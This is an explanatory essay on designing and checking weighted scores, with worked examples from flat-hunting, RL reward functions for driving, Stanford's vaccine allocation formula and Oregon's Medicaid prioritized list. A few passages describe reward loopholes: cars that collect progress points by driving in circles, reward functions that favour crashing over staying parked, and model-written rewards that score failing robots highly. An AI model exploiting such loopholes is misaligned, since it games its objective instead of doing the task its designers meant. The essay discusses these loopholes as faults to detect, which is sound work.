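Suppose the tenant replaces commute with two attributes, time on the train and time on foot. Their weights should add up to the old weight for commute, since nothing about the flats or the tenant has changed. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight three objectives divided into three to six attributes in total. The objectives described in more detail got significantly more weight. This happened with several methods, though the effect was somewhat smaller when the researchers derived the weights from judgments of whole options. Marttunen and colleagues reviewed five experiments on splitting, and the split and unsplit weights differed in all five.

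Pöyhönen reports one set of answers in which people gave a branch of the problem about half the weight on average when they judged it whole, and 0.64 when they judged it as four parts. These averages can mislead, because one of the people included in them was almost perfectly consistent, giving the branch 0.77 whole and 0.79 in parts. Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen later reported in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001) that splitting an attribute can also lower its weight.

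In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, Jacobi and Hobbs explain the usual increase in a split attribute's weight with a model in which people start from equal weights and adjust too little. With four attributes, commute would start at a quarter of the weight, and splitting it in two would raise that to two-fifths. A correction based on this model could easily overcorrect for people who don't behave this way.

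The effect also appears outside classrooms. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tested local residents and students on a real decision about regulating a lake and river system. Marttunen and colleagues report that the bias appeared even though participants had instructions to avoid it. Their own analysis of 61 environmental and energy decisions also suggests that how analysts group attributes can substantially affect the weights, although they found no general tendency towards equal weights. A tenant can check for the bias by weighting the attributes both split and unsplit, then resolve any difference.

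### How far crude weights will do

These errors matter less because scores with poor weights often still rank options well. In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment, using the students' faulty weights instead of the correct ones changed which option scored best in only 3 of 40 cases.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives stronger evidence. It compares human judges with additive scores on five prediction tasks. Some scores used random weights that counted each attribute in the right direction, and others weighted every attribute equally. The table shows how closely the predictions correlated with the outcomes, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

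| Outcome | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best-fitting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Illinois students' grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

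The best-fitting weights have an unfair advantage, because the researchers chose them to fit the same cases. For the Oregon faculty ratings, weights fitted to some students and tested on others reached only 0.38, below the 0.48 for equal weights. (The figure of 0.19 for the Oregon admissions committee is shaky, as it comes from 23 of the 111 students.)

The ellipses are the most surprising case, because equal separate weights reached 0.97 even though the formula for each ellipse's value consisted entirely of interactions. The experimenters had multiplied size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and added the three products. Separate weights worked because more of any attribute always raised the value, whatever the other two were. Dawes makes this a condition for crude scores to work. The tenant's floor and lift don't meet it, because a higher floor is better with a lift and worse without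 one, and no choice of separate weights can represent that.

Crude scores also need the attributes to be on a common scale, and good levels of one attribute must not tend to come with bad levels of another. Dawes calculates that if X and Y are uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, so doubling the weight of the wrong attribute does limited damage. The same calculation gives 0.50 if X and Y have a correlation of −0.5, and 0 if it is −0.8. Low rents and short commutes tend to be negatively correlated, because flats close to workplaces cost more. In a city where their correlation was −0.8, a tenant who cared twice as much about rent and one who cared twice as much about commuting would have unrelated rankings, and equal weights would serve neither of them well.

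Dawes's best-known application has the same difficulty. In the 1970s, officials in Denver disagreed about which bullets the police should use. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers which attributes mattered, and they named stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman used equal ones, and the city council accepted the highest-scoring bullet. It had more stopping power than the old bullet and was less likely to injure people.

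Dawes notes that any weighting would have picked one of eight bullets, because every other bullet was worse than some rival on either stopping power or harm and no better on the other measure. Among those eight, more stopping power always meant more harm, so the choice depended entirely on the weights. The ratings for serious injury and risk to bystanders were also almost perfectly correlated, so equal weights on the three attributes gave about two-thirds of the score to what was nearly a single concern. If the policymakers had listed that concern once, it would have had half the score.

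## Checking that a score does what its authors meant

Anyone who read the Denver scheme could see that its three weights were equal, but not that two of them covered nearly the same concern. Most scores have this problem. People state preferences about outcomes, such as which flat to live in, but a score assigns numbers to separate levels, and nobody has checked how those numbers combine. A tenant who approves a weight of 0.5 for rent and 0.3 for commute has not approved the ranking of any two flats. To find out what they have approved, people who design a score have to work out its consequences and compare them with what they said they wanted.

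### What the points are worth in euros and crashes

The easiest check is to compute the implied trade-offs, meaning how much of one attribute offsets a given amount of another in the total. In the tenant's original score, cutting the commute from 45 minutes to 15 adds 30 points. To cancel that gain, a rent of €1,000, which earns 35 points, would have to rise until it earned only 5. On a straight line between €1,200 (20 points) and €1,400 (0 points), that rent is €1,350. The 30 minutes are therefore worth €350 a month under this score, which is within the range of €200 to €400 implied by the tenant's own choices.

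The lift's 10 points match this tenant's preferences less well. At the same rent, they are worth €133 a month even on the ground floor, where the tenant has no use for a lift.

The same calculation works for risks. Developers who train a driving system by reinforcement learning write a reward function that gives points during each drive. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use an example in which a successful drive earns 10 points, a crash −50 and staying parked 0. If a drive succeeds with probability p, driving and staying parked are worth the same when

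10p − 50(1 − p) = 0,

which gives p = 5/6, or five successful drives for each crash. If crashes happen halfway along the route, the car covers five and a half route lengths per collision, or 55 km on a 10 km route. A penalty of 50 looks severe beside a reward of 10, but under these numbers a car that crashes every 60 km scores better than one that never leaves its parking space.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) applied this test to published research. It reviewed 19 papers and examined 10 closely, nine of which gave enough detail for the calculation. In seven of the nine, a drive that ended in a crash halfway scored higher than staying parked. The other two ranked these outcomes correctly but still allowed far too many crashes. Even under the strictest of the nine scoring functions, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American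 aged 16 or 17 and still pass.

The figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, but hardly rough enough to explain a factor of 2,000. One of the nine functions was for a racing game, where real-world safety is the wrong standard. Knox and colleagues also ignored discounting (counting later rewards for less), which nearly all the papers used in training. Their results therefore describe the objectives as written, which may have differed somewhat from those the systems were trained on.

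A small crash penalty may help a car that is still learning, because it crashes often and a large penalty could teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues say developers can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves, keeping the true value written down separately. All eight research teams that described their process instead adjusted the reward by trial and error until the trained car behaved acceptably. A reward function tuned this way may suit one learning algorithm on one set of roads but have unknown effects elsewhere. In at least 13 of the 19 papers, the reward also included hints about how to drive, such as staying near the centre of the lane, which is the wrong thing to do when a cyclist is wobbling beside the car.

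Practice has changed unevenly in the five years since the audit. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards, and noted that some of the audit's checks are impractical to do by hand. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, replaced the usual sum of many terms with a reward based mainly on how much of the route the car completes. Infractions either end the drive or scale that reward down, so the value of progress depends on how safely the car drives. Their system beat others trained with more complicated rewards by a large margin on a simulated driving benchmark. But the reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) still includes a deduction for distance from the centre of the lane.

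### Improvements that lower the score, and the ends of the list

Improving one attribute while the others stay the same should never lower the score. Testing for this exposed 1,425 faults in the older conversion method for health states. In the tenant's case, rent, commute and lift are the attributes with an agreed better direction, and the test takes six comparisons for an additive score and 138 for a full table.

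Knox and colleagues describe a version of this check for behaviour. The developer takes a recorded drive with something objectionable in it, edits out only that part, and scores both versions. If the original scores higher, the reward function probably has a loophole. A typical loophole lets a car collect points for progress indefinitely by driving in circles. Developers now also have language models write reward functions, and these can have loopholes too. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) tested two such methods on 20 robot-hand tasks and found that 10.4% of one method's functions and 4.7% of the other's gave high rewards to robots that were failing the task.

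The next check is to sort the options by score and read both ends of the list. With the tenant's separate points lists for floor and lift, the lowest-scoring flat costs €1,400, is 45 minutes away and is on the ground floor of a building without a lift. The same flat on the top floor scores higher, an error that a tenant with a bad knee would notice at once. The top of the list matters even more when a machine makes the choice, because it will choose from there.

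Reading the options at the ends of the ranking can miss faults, since the cases that expose them may not look extreme. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a program chose driving situations likely to reveal mistakes in a reward function. With simulated designers, its choices led to better reward functions than random situations or situations picked for their difficulty. In one revealing case, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles.

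When the options are real people, a score's authors can check it by scoring everyone and seeing who comes first. Stanford's hospital did this too late in December 2020, when it had 5,000 doses of a COVID-19 vaccine for its staff. Stanford Health Care had promised in its *COVID-19 Vaccine Media Kit* to focus first on those serving patients "in higher acuity settings". A formula gave each employee a score from 0 to 3.48, and the highest scorers went on the list for the first doses. The list included seven of the roughly 1,300 residents, the doctors in training who treated many of the COVID-19 patients. It also included some senior doctors who were working from home.

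The formula used no machine learning, and each of its parts can be defended. It gave points for being 65 or older, or 25 or younger, so a 29-year-old resident got no points for age. It also gave points based on how common COVID-19 was in the employee's job and department. According to ProPublica's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020), residents heard that they had no assigned location to enter in the calculation. BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) noted that two of the job-based factors seemed oddly similar, which raises the same worry about double counting as the Denver bullets. *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* (Ross and Brodwin, 2020) reported that the formula apparently took no account of who was actually seeing patients, so a 68-year-old clinician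 holding appointments by video could count as high-risk.

In The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020), the head of the paediatrics department explained that most residents were in line for one of the first 10,000 doses. The leaders had not realised that almost none would get one of the first 5,000. They would have seen this if they had sorted the staff by score and drawn a line at 5,000. Andrew Beam, an epidemiologist at Harvard, told Ross and Brodwin that the hospital could have emailed staff to ask for their job, age and level of training, and quickly seen who would get the doses.

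The chief residents said the leaders knew of the error three days before the first vaccinations. The chief medical officer declined to say whether they did, but said the lists were for review and people had taken them as final. After a protest, the hospital dropped the formula and asked departments to name the people at highest risk. More than 600 residents and fellows were vaccinated within days. The University of California's hospital in San Francisco had never used such a formula. Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line* reports that the San Francisco hospital put everyone who worked in its highest-risk areas, from doctors to cleaners, into one priority group.

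### Choices held back for testing

The checks so far detect particular kinds of fault. A more general test is to record the tenant's choices between pairs of flats, hold some back before anyone sets the points, and later count how many of the held-back choices the score predicts correctly.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues turn the count into a number they call the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Let P be the number of pairs on which person and score agree, and Q the number on which they disagree. Let X be the number of pairs that only the score treats as equal, and Y the number that only the person does. The coefficient is

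(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. If the score agrees with the tenant on 17 of 20 pairs, disagrees on two, and gives equal points to both options in one pair where the tenant had a preference, the coefficient is 15/√(20 × 19) = 0.77.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested whether this number helps people write a reward function. They asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights for a simulated lunar lander so that the totals matched an expert's choices between video clips of landings. Five participants saw the total that their weights gave each clip, and the other six also saw the coefficient. The researchers then trained landers on each participant's final weights. Landers trained on weights from the group that saw the coefficient touched down on the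 pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other group.

The groups were tiny. With five people and a standard error of 20 percentage points, the 20% must mean that about one person's weights worked nearly every time and the other four's almost never did. All five could see, pair by pair, whether their totals matched the expert's choices, but this was usually not enough to produce weights that worked. Participants who saw the coefficient still changed their weights 44 times on average. Once someone has tuned weights to match a set of choices, those choices are no longer a fair test of the weights, so the landings are better evidence here.

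A score can also do well on held-back pairs and still have a serious error in a single bin. The tenant's 72 flats form 72 × 71 / 2 = 2,556 pairs. If one flat is in the wrong place and the others are in the right order, at most 71 pairs come out wrong, because only 71 include that flat. All 71 are wrong only if the flat belongs at one end of the list and sits at the other. Even then, a random pair has only a 1 in 36 chance of revealing the error. If the tester draws each pair at random from the full set, the chance of missing it is (35/36)¹⁰⁰, or about 6%, with 100 pairs, and 57% with 20 pairs. A flat only ten places out of position affects ten pairs, and 100 random pairs would miss the error 68% of the time.

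Choosing the pairs deliberately works much better. If the tenant confirms that they prefer each flat to the next one down the list, those 71 answers establish the whole ranking, provided the tenant's preferences are transitive. But neighbouring flats are the hardest to tell apart, so the tenant is most likely to make mistakes on these pairs.

With ten attributes of five levels each, there are 9,765,625 bins, and 1,000 random pairs have about a 1 in 4,900 chance of including any given one. An even chance would take 3.4 million pairs. Random pairs are still useful for estimating how often the score is wrong overall. If the score orders 300 random pairs correctly, the tester can be about 95% confident that it misorders fewer than 1% of pairs. But a program that picks the highest-scoring option will choose a bin that has far too many points, however rare it is, so the tester also needs to inspect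 the top of the list separately.

An error in an additive score is easier to find than a single wrong entry in a full table. A wrong value for one rent affects 18 flats, and 972 of the 2,556 pairs, or 38%, contain exactly one of those flats. Not all of these pairs come out in the wrong order, but there are far more chances to notice the mistake.

### Proving a stated property

Some preferences are precise enough to check without sampling. Suppose the tenant says that no flat at €1,400 should rank above a flat at €1,200 or less. With an additive score, we can check this by comparing the best flat at €1,400 with the worst at €1,200. The best has a 15-minute commute, a top floor and a lift, and gets 0 + 30 + 10 + 10 = 50 points. The worst gets 20 points for its rent and nothing else, so these two flats are a counterexample. To satisfy the tenant, the difference in points between rents of €1,200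 and €1,400 would have to be more than 50, or the program could remove flats at €1,400 before scoring the rest.

The best and worst cases are harder to find by hand when attributes interact or vary continuously. An SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetical conditions, can search for them. The analyst enters the scoring rule and the opposite of the desired property, for example that two flats differ only in price and the cheaper one scores lower. If the solver finds such a pair, the property fails. If it proves that no such pair can exist, the property holds for every possible flat. The solver may also run out of time, which becomes likely when the score is a large neural network. A proof covers only the rule as written, so it will not detect inaccurate data, such as a listing that advertises a lift that is always broken.

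### Turning learned weights into words

It's hard to state properties of a score whose weights have no recognisable meaning. A model that learns preferences from text may describe each option with thousands of numbers, none of which stands for an attribute such as rent. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) presents a way to express such a model's conclusions in ordinary language so that people can correct them.

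A language model reads pairs of options and writes reasons for choosing each one. It then condenses the reasons into a small set of named attributes, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or emotional depth for films, and judges which option in a pair has more of each. From these judgments, the method finds which combination of the original 4,096 numbers corresponds to each name. A person's choices can then be explained with ten named weights. After each choice, the program showed participants three of its conclusions, such as that they liked action-heavy films. Some participants could keep or delete each conclusion, and others could change it to any of five levels from "prefer to skip" to "love".

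The researchers tested this with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films. Each person made 20 choices, and the model predicted each one from the other 19. Using the ten named attributes instead of ten random combinations of the numbers raised accuracy by 8.1 percentage points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films. On dilemmas, people's corrections raised accuracy by a further 4.5 points when they could keep or delete conclusions and 2.3 when they chose a level. On films, choosing a level added 2.6 points, but keeping or deleting produced no gain (the estimate was −0.7).

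Even so, people in that last group clearly preferred the summary that included their corrections, and they rated its predictions as more accurate. Someone's agreement with a description of their tastes is therefore weak evidence that it predicts their choices. It would be safer to let people edit the words and then test the edited model on choices they have already made. The ten named attributes also captured only about 15% of the variation between options in dilemmas and films, and a set of 15 captured 6% for chatbot answers, although options can vary a great deal in ways that don't affect anyone's choice.

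### What the score is checked against

All of these tests need a statement of what people want, and that statement can be vague, mistaken or missing. People could tell from Stanford's promise about higher-acuity settings that a list with seven residents on it was wrong, but not how many extra points a 68-year-old nurse should get over a 30-year-old one in the same ward. Jeffrey Bien, a cancer doctor in training at Stanford, told Ross and Brodwin that a formula for preventing deaths would differ from one for preventing infections. Until the hospital decided how much each of those goals mattered, no calculation could show whether the points for age were right.

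General principles leave a lot of room for interpretation, so it is hard to check a score against them. Parker, Persad and Peek (2022), in *Errors in Converting Principles to Protocols*, argue that the US vaccine advisory committee broke its own principles, which were to maximise benefits, promote justice and reduce health inequities. One of their examples is the committee's use of age 75 or over as the only sign of a high risk of death in one phase of the rollout. The argument is persuasive, but it took three specialists to make it, and someone else could read "promote justice" differently.

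People may also change their minds when they see the results, as Oregon's officials did with their first ranking of treatments and as people do with lists built from their own ratings. It is then unclear whether the score or the original statement was wrong. A score can also pass all these checks and still rank a flat that bans pets first if the tenant never mentions their dog.

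## Oregon's attempt to rank treatments by formula

Officials in Oregon faced the same question in 1990, when they rejected the first ranking produced by a formula for deciding which medical treatments the state would pay for. They had asked the public how bad various health problems were and used the answers to compute a rank for every treatment.

### The law and the list

Medicaid is the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The states run it with federal money and under federal rules. A state that runs short of money can insure fewer people, pay doctors less or cover fewer treatments. Oregon chose to cover fewer treatments and did so openly. According to the state's overview, *The Prioritized List*, Senate Bill 27 of 1989 extended Medicaid to Oregonians below the federal poverty level and based their benefits on a ranked list of services.

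The law gave a new Health Services Commission the job of ranking treatments. *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, by DiPrete and Coffman, who were both on the state's staff at the time, describes how the commission worked. Its eleven members were five physicians, a public health nurse, a social worker and four representatives of people who buy and use health care. The legislature would decide how far down the list to fund treatments, but it could not change the order.

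John Kitzhaber, the emergency physician who led the reform as president of the state senate, quotes the commission's instructions in *The Oregon Health Plan*. The commission had to rank services "from the most important to the least important", according to their comparative benefits to the whole population covered. These instructions left open whether the most important treatment is the one that does most for each patient or for each dollar.

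Each option on the list paired a condition with a treatment, such as pneumonia with antibiotics. The commission defined these pairs by the codes doctors use for diagnoses and procedures, and worked with hundreds of specialists to assess thousands of pairs. For each pair, it wanted to know what would probably happen to patients with the treatment, with an alternative, and with no treatment. Few studies had measured this, so most entries came from clinical experience. The commission also held twelve public hearings and about 50 focus groups, but relied on a telephone survey for numbers to put into a formula.

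### Turning telephone answers into a health score

The commission needed a single scale for health to compare outcomes as different as a cured infection and a repaired hip. It adapted the Quality of Well-Being scale, which Robert Kaplan and colleagues had developed in California. The scale describes a patient by one of 21 symptoms and by their level of mobility (three levels), physical activity (three) and social activity (five), which gives 945 combinations. In the 1970s its developers selected 343 of these, divided them into eight sets of about 40, and had 866 residents of the San Diego area each rate one set. They fitted an additive score to the ratings, with good health at 1 and death at 0.

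*Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* works through an example. A patient has a cough and spends most of the day in bed. The patient cannot work but can manage self-care, and has no limitation on the mobility scale. The score is

W = 1 − 0.257 (cough) − 0.077 (in bed) − 0.061 (cannot work) − 0 (mobility) = 0.605.

Ten years in this state count as about six well-years, the scale's term for quality-adjusted life years.

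Oregon wanted weights from its own population, so in early 1990 interviewers made about 4,500 calls and completed 1,001 interviews. They asked people to imagine each of 23 symptoms and six limitations as permanent and rate it from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (good health). If a respondent rated the best possible health 90 and trouble talking 72, the difference implied that trouble talking takes 0.18 off a person's score. Each problem's weight was the average of these differences across respondents. Clinicians could then describe a patient's condition using at most one symptom and at most one limitation in each of mobility, physical activity and social activity. This allows 24 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 648 descriptions, which the additive score covered with 29 weights.

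The interviewers asked about nearly all the symptoms one at a time but about the limitations in bundles. They first described someone who had to stay in a hospital or nursing home, needed help to eat or go to the bathroom, lost consciousness from seizures or coma, and was in bed or in a wheelchair that someone else controlled. They then removed one problem at a time until only the bed or wheelchair remained. Analysts got each weight by subtracting one average rating from the next. The deduction for losing consciousness was how much it lowered the rating of someone who already had the other three problems, while the deduction for the bed or wheelchair was the full distance between its rating and the best health. The interviewers reduced a second bundle in the same way to a walker or a wheelchair under the person's own control.

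For 15 of the 27 items that both surveys covered, Oregon's weights were within 20% of California's. Three were very far apart, and all three came from the bundles:

| Problem | Oregon's deduction | California's deduction |
|---|---|---|
| In bed, or in a wheelchair someone else controls | 0.560 | 0.077 |
| Walker, or wheelchair under own control | 0.373 | 0.060 |
| Losing consciousness | 0.114 | 0.407 |

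The four deductions from the first bundle add up to 0.829. That total is right for a patient with all four problems, since the subtractions cancel and leave the difference between the bundle and best health. But a patient whose only problem is seizures loses just 0.114. Being overweight or having acne counted as about twice as bad as losing consciousness, even among respondents whose answers were fully consistent (0.232 against 0.117).

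The likely cause is an interaction. Losing consciousness makes less difference to someone already confined to a hospital bed than to someone who drives to work. The interviewers measured its effect for the person in bed, and the additive score applied the result to both.

### Cost per well-year

The commission's formula divided the cost of a treatment by the well-years it adds:

cost per well-year = c / (Y × (W₁ − W₀)).

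Here c is the cost, Y is how many years the benefit lasts, and W₁ and W₀ are patients' average health scores with and without the treatment, weighted by the probability of each outcome. The pair with the lowest cost per well-year comes first, which is the standard rule in health economics. Hadorn, in *Oregon priority setting process*, quotes the usual justification that spending a budget in this order buys the most health.

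Suppose a tooth cap costs $50 and raises a patient's score by 0.1 for four years, which is 0.4 well-years at $125 each. An operation for appendicitis costs $5,000 and saves the life of a patient who then lives 40 healthy years, which is 40 well-years, also at $125 each. The formula ranks the two treatments equally, since $5,000 would buy either one operation or 100 tooth caps, and either would produce 40 well-years.

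Baron and Ubel (2001), in *Revising a priority list based on cost-effectiveness*, report that the real list ranked surgery for appendicitis and for ectopic pregnancy, both of which can kill, about the same as dental caps for teeth with exposed or nearly exposed pulp. DiPrete and Coffman give the example of treatment for crooked teeth caused by thumb-sucking, one of the cheap and effective remedies for minor problems that ranked above moderately expensive and moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions. The list conflicted with the judgment of every commissioner, physician or not, and the commission never sent it to the legislature.

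The second list had 709 pairs, although Baron and Ubel give that number as the length of this first list. In July 1991 the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that legislators had just drawn the funding line at number 587 on a list of 709, and the Office of Technology Assessment gives the same two numbers for the list that Oregon sent to Washington for approval. Dixon and Welch (1991), in *Priority setting*, report that an earlier version of the second list had 714 pairs.

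### Why the formula and the commissioners disagreed

Tengs, Meyer and colleagues (1996), in *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness*, ruled out the possibility that the list had failed to follow the formula. They compared four versions of the list with the cost-effectiveness figures that Oregon had collected and with figures from published economic analyses. The table shows the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

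| List | With Oregon's own figures | With published analyses |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 0.99 | −0.08 |
| 1991 | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| 1992 | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| 1993 | −0.03 | 0.24 |

The 1990 list followed its own criterion almost perfectly, but its order was essentially uncorrelated with economists' published findings on the same treatments. This suggests that the formula's inputs were very poor. The published analyses also contain errors and use various methods, but that would hardly reduce the correlation to zero if both sets of figures were any good. The 1991 list, which the commissioners ordered largely by judgment, agreed better with the published analyses than the 1990 list did.

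The survey is an obvious possible source of error. Of the 1,001 respondents, 38% gave at least one logically inconsistent answer. Some rated a symptom above the best possible health or below the worst, and others rated a person with two limitations as better off than a person with only one of them. Eight people rated the worst state above the best. The interviewers never reminded respondents of their earlier ratings, so many had probably forgotten them.

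The commission kept all the answers, partly because it wanted a representative sample. Dropping the inconsistent respondents would have removed a larger share of the poor, whom the programme was for, since half of those below the poverty level had given inconsistent answers, compared with 37% of those above it. Keeping them also seems to have done little harm. The average weights of the consistent and inconsistent respondents had a correlation of 0.98, and when the Office of Technology Assessment corrected for the inconsistencies, 49 pairs moved by ten lines or more, but none crossed the funding line. That test used the 1991 ordering method, in which the survey mattered less than in 1990, so the effect on the first list may have been larger. Correcting for inconsistencies also doesn't fix the weights from the bundled questions, because people who answered those questions perfectly would have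 produced the same distortion.

Better figures would have changed the rankings of many treatments, but tooth caps and treatment for appendicitis might still have tied, as they do in the made-up example, where every number is accurate. According to Baron and Ubel, Hadorn blamed cost-effectiveness itself, because it ignores what he and others call the rule of rescue. People feel a special duty to save someone whose life is in danger, and they do not think that small benefits to other people, however many, can outweigh it. If Hadorn was right, the commissioners were right to reject the list, because the formula left out something that they and the public cared about.

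Others thought the formula could work if it started from different questions. The survey asked people to rate how bad a condition is for the person who has it, not to decide whom to treat first. Baron and Ubel describe someone who places a condition halfway between death and normal health, a score of 0.5. Taken literally, that rating implies that curing 100 people of the condition is worth as much as saving 50 lives. But the same person might rather save 25 lives than cure the 100, so the condition should score 0.75 or more when the purpose is to set priorities.

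Ratings are especially doubtful for minor problems. In an earlier study by Ubel and colleagues, people rated life with a small, harmless cyst on the hand at 92 on average, where 0 is as bad as death and 100 is perfect health. These ratings imply that removing cysts from 13 people does more good than saving one person's life, if the benefits last equally long. Few respondents can have meant this. They may have thought of 92 as a high score, and a 100-point scale leaves little room for problems a thousand times less serious than death. A formula that divides by cost then magnifies the error, because treatments for minor problems are often cheap.

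The rule of rescue and the inflated ratings would both lead people to find cheap treatments for minor problems too high on the list, so the commissioners' reaction doesn't show which explanation is right. Baron and Ubel tested a third explanation, that people pay less attention to cost when they read a list than when they give ratings. If the ratings were inflated, the remedy is to ask better questions, such as choices between groups of patients, but a true rule of rescue requires a formula that does more than add up well-years.

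### Where the number of cases mattered

Part of Oregon's trouble was that it had too many combinations to examine. Nobody could rate all 648 descriptions of health over the telephone, so the commission relied on an additive score, but the weights it derived from bundled questions were wrong outside the bundle. California's researchers also had too many combinations, and they handled the problem better by having people rate whole combinations and fitting the weights to all the ratings at once.

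The number of pairs caused a similar shortage of evidence. Each of the thousands of pairs needed its own figures for cost, duration of benefit and the probabilities of several outcomes with and without treatment. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that existing information on health outcomes was "entirely inadequate" for a scientific ranking of all health services.

Even so, the pairs were too coarse. A diagnosis code can cover both mild and severe cases, and DiPrete and Coffman mention psoriasis as a condition for which the commission had to write separate guidelines. Patients can also have more than one condition. Oregon generally does not cover allergy shots for allergic rhinitis, but it does for a patient who also has asthma, because treating the rhinitis would improve the asthma (Sandoe 2025, *Prioritized List Conversation Follow-Ups*). This is an interaction between two lines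 of the list. The 641 lines in the 2026 list can form 205,120 combinations of two, so the state handles such patients through individual exceptions instead of adding lines.

The number of cases did not cause the tie between tooth caps and appendicitis. Each was a single pair with its own figures, and the commissioners saw the problem by comparing the two entries. Splitting the pairs more finely, or valuing all 648 health descriptions separately, would not have stopped the formula from trading one life for 100 teeth. The objection that nearly defeated the second list was also unrelated to the number of cases, since it concerned whose ratings should count.

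### Ranked categories and moves by hand

The commission gave up the formula and sorted the condition-treatment pairs into 17 categories, which it ranked mainly by what it had heard from the public. The top category was treatment that brings full recovery from acute conditions that would otherwise be fatal. Maternity care was second, followed by treatment for acute fatal conditions without full recovery, preventive care for children, and treatment for chronic fatal conditions. Treatments that bring little or no improvement in quality of life were last. Within each category, the commission ordered pairs by effectiveness and cost.

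An operation for appendicitis fits the first category, so it ranks above tooth caps however many of them the same money would buy. The ranking of categories therefore looks like the rule of rescue in practice, although the commissioners also placed maternity care and children's check-ups above treatment for chronic fatal diseases. But a strict order of categories is as crude in its way as a ratio, because it puts the least useful treatment in one category above the most useful treatment in the next, however little the categories differ.

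The commissioners corrected this by moving pairs up or down by hand. According to Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013), over 70% of lines needed such adjustments under the old method. With that many exceptions, the category scheme was more of a starting point than a preference function, and nobody could have used it to predict where a new treatment would go. The Office of Technology Assessment likewise found that the order ultimately depended on the commissioners' judgment.

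### The disability-law objection

Oregon needed federal permission to drop treatments that Medicaid normally covers. On 3 August 1992 Louis Sullivan, the federal health secretary, refused it, saying the list conflicted with the Americans with Disabilities Act. *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List* (Terdal, 2024) reproduces the refusal and the legal analysis behind it.

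The analysis objected that the survey "quantifies stereotypic assumptions about persons with disabilities". Research had found that people who don't have a disability systematically rate life with it lower than people who do, and Oregon's commission had reported the same pattern in its own survey. The scores affect who gets treatment. With Oregon's weights, a treatment that saves patients' lives but leaves them in a wheelchair controlled by someone else earns at most 0.44 of a well-year for each year of life. California's weight for the same limitation would give 0.923, so much of this penalty may have come from the order of the telephone questions.

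Oregon's lawyers replied that the survey did influence the list, but only to a limited extent. The state had tested this by replacing every survey value with 0.5. The change moved more than 120 services by at least 30 places, more than 50 services by at least 50 places, and one by 161. The federal analysis treated this as an appreciable effect, which seems fair for a list of 709 services.

It also objected to particular lines on the list. Liver transplants were at line 366 for most patients with cirrhosis, but at line 690, below the funding cutoff, for those whose cirrhosis was due to alcohol. The analysis found no medical reason for the difference and argued that Oregon was refusing treatment because of a disability, alcoholism. Three months earlier, the Office of Technology Assessment had judged that the list as a whole, with the cutoff at line 587, was neither irrational nor discriminatory.

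Oregon dropped the survey from its method. DiPrete and Coffman write that the federal government would accept only two objective factors, whether a treatment prevents death and what it costs, and that the commissioners agreed reluctantly because they wanted to extend coverage. Tengs and colleagues describe the 1993 list as ranked mainly by improvement in five-year survival and by human judgment. When the state began using its list in 1994, the ranking included no numbers from the 1,001 interviews, and the public's values influenced it only through what the commissioners remembered of them.

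### A second formula

The commission tried a formula again in 2006, and the state has used the resulting method since 2008. Each line goes into one of nine categories, which have weights instead of a strict order. Maternity and newborn care has a weight of 100, prevention 95, management of chronic disease 75, reproductive services 70, comfort care 65, treatment of fatal conditions 40, treatment of nonfatal conditions 20, conditions that clear up by themselves 5, and inconsequential care 1. A line's score is

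category weight × impact × effectiveness × need.

The impact score adds 0 to 10 points for the treatment's effect on healthy life and 0 to 5 points each for the suffering the condition causes, the condition's effects on other people, and the vulnerability of the patients. Treatments for fatal and nonfatal conditions can get up to 5 more points for preventing complications. Effectiveness is scored from 0 to 5, need is the share of cases that require medical services, and cost is used only to break ties.

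Treatment of schizophrenia scores 75 × (8 + 4 + 4 + 0) × 3 × 1 = 3,600, while treatment of minor sprains scores 5 × (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) × 2 × 0.1 = 2. Because the formula multiplies by effectiveness, a treatment that does not work scores 0 however severe the disease. Adding separate points for severity and effectiveness would not ensure this.

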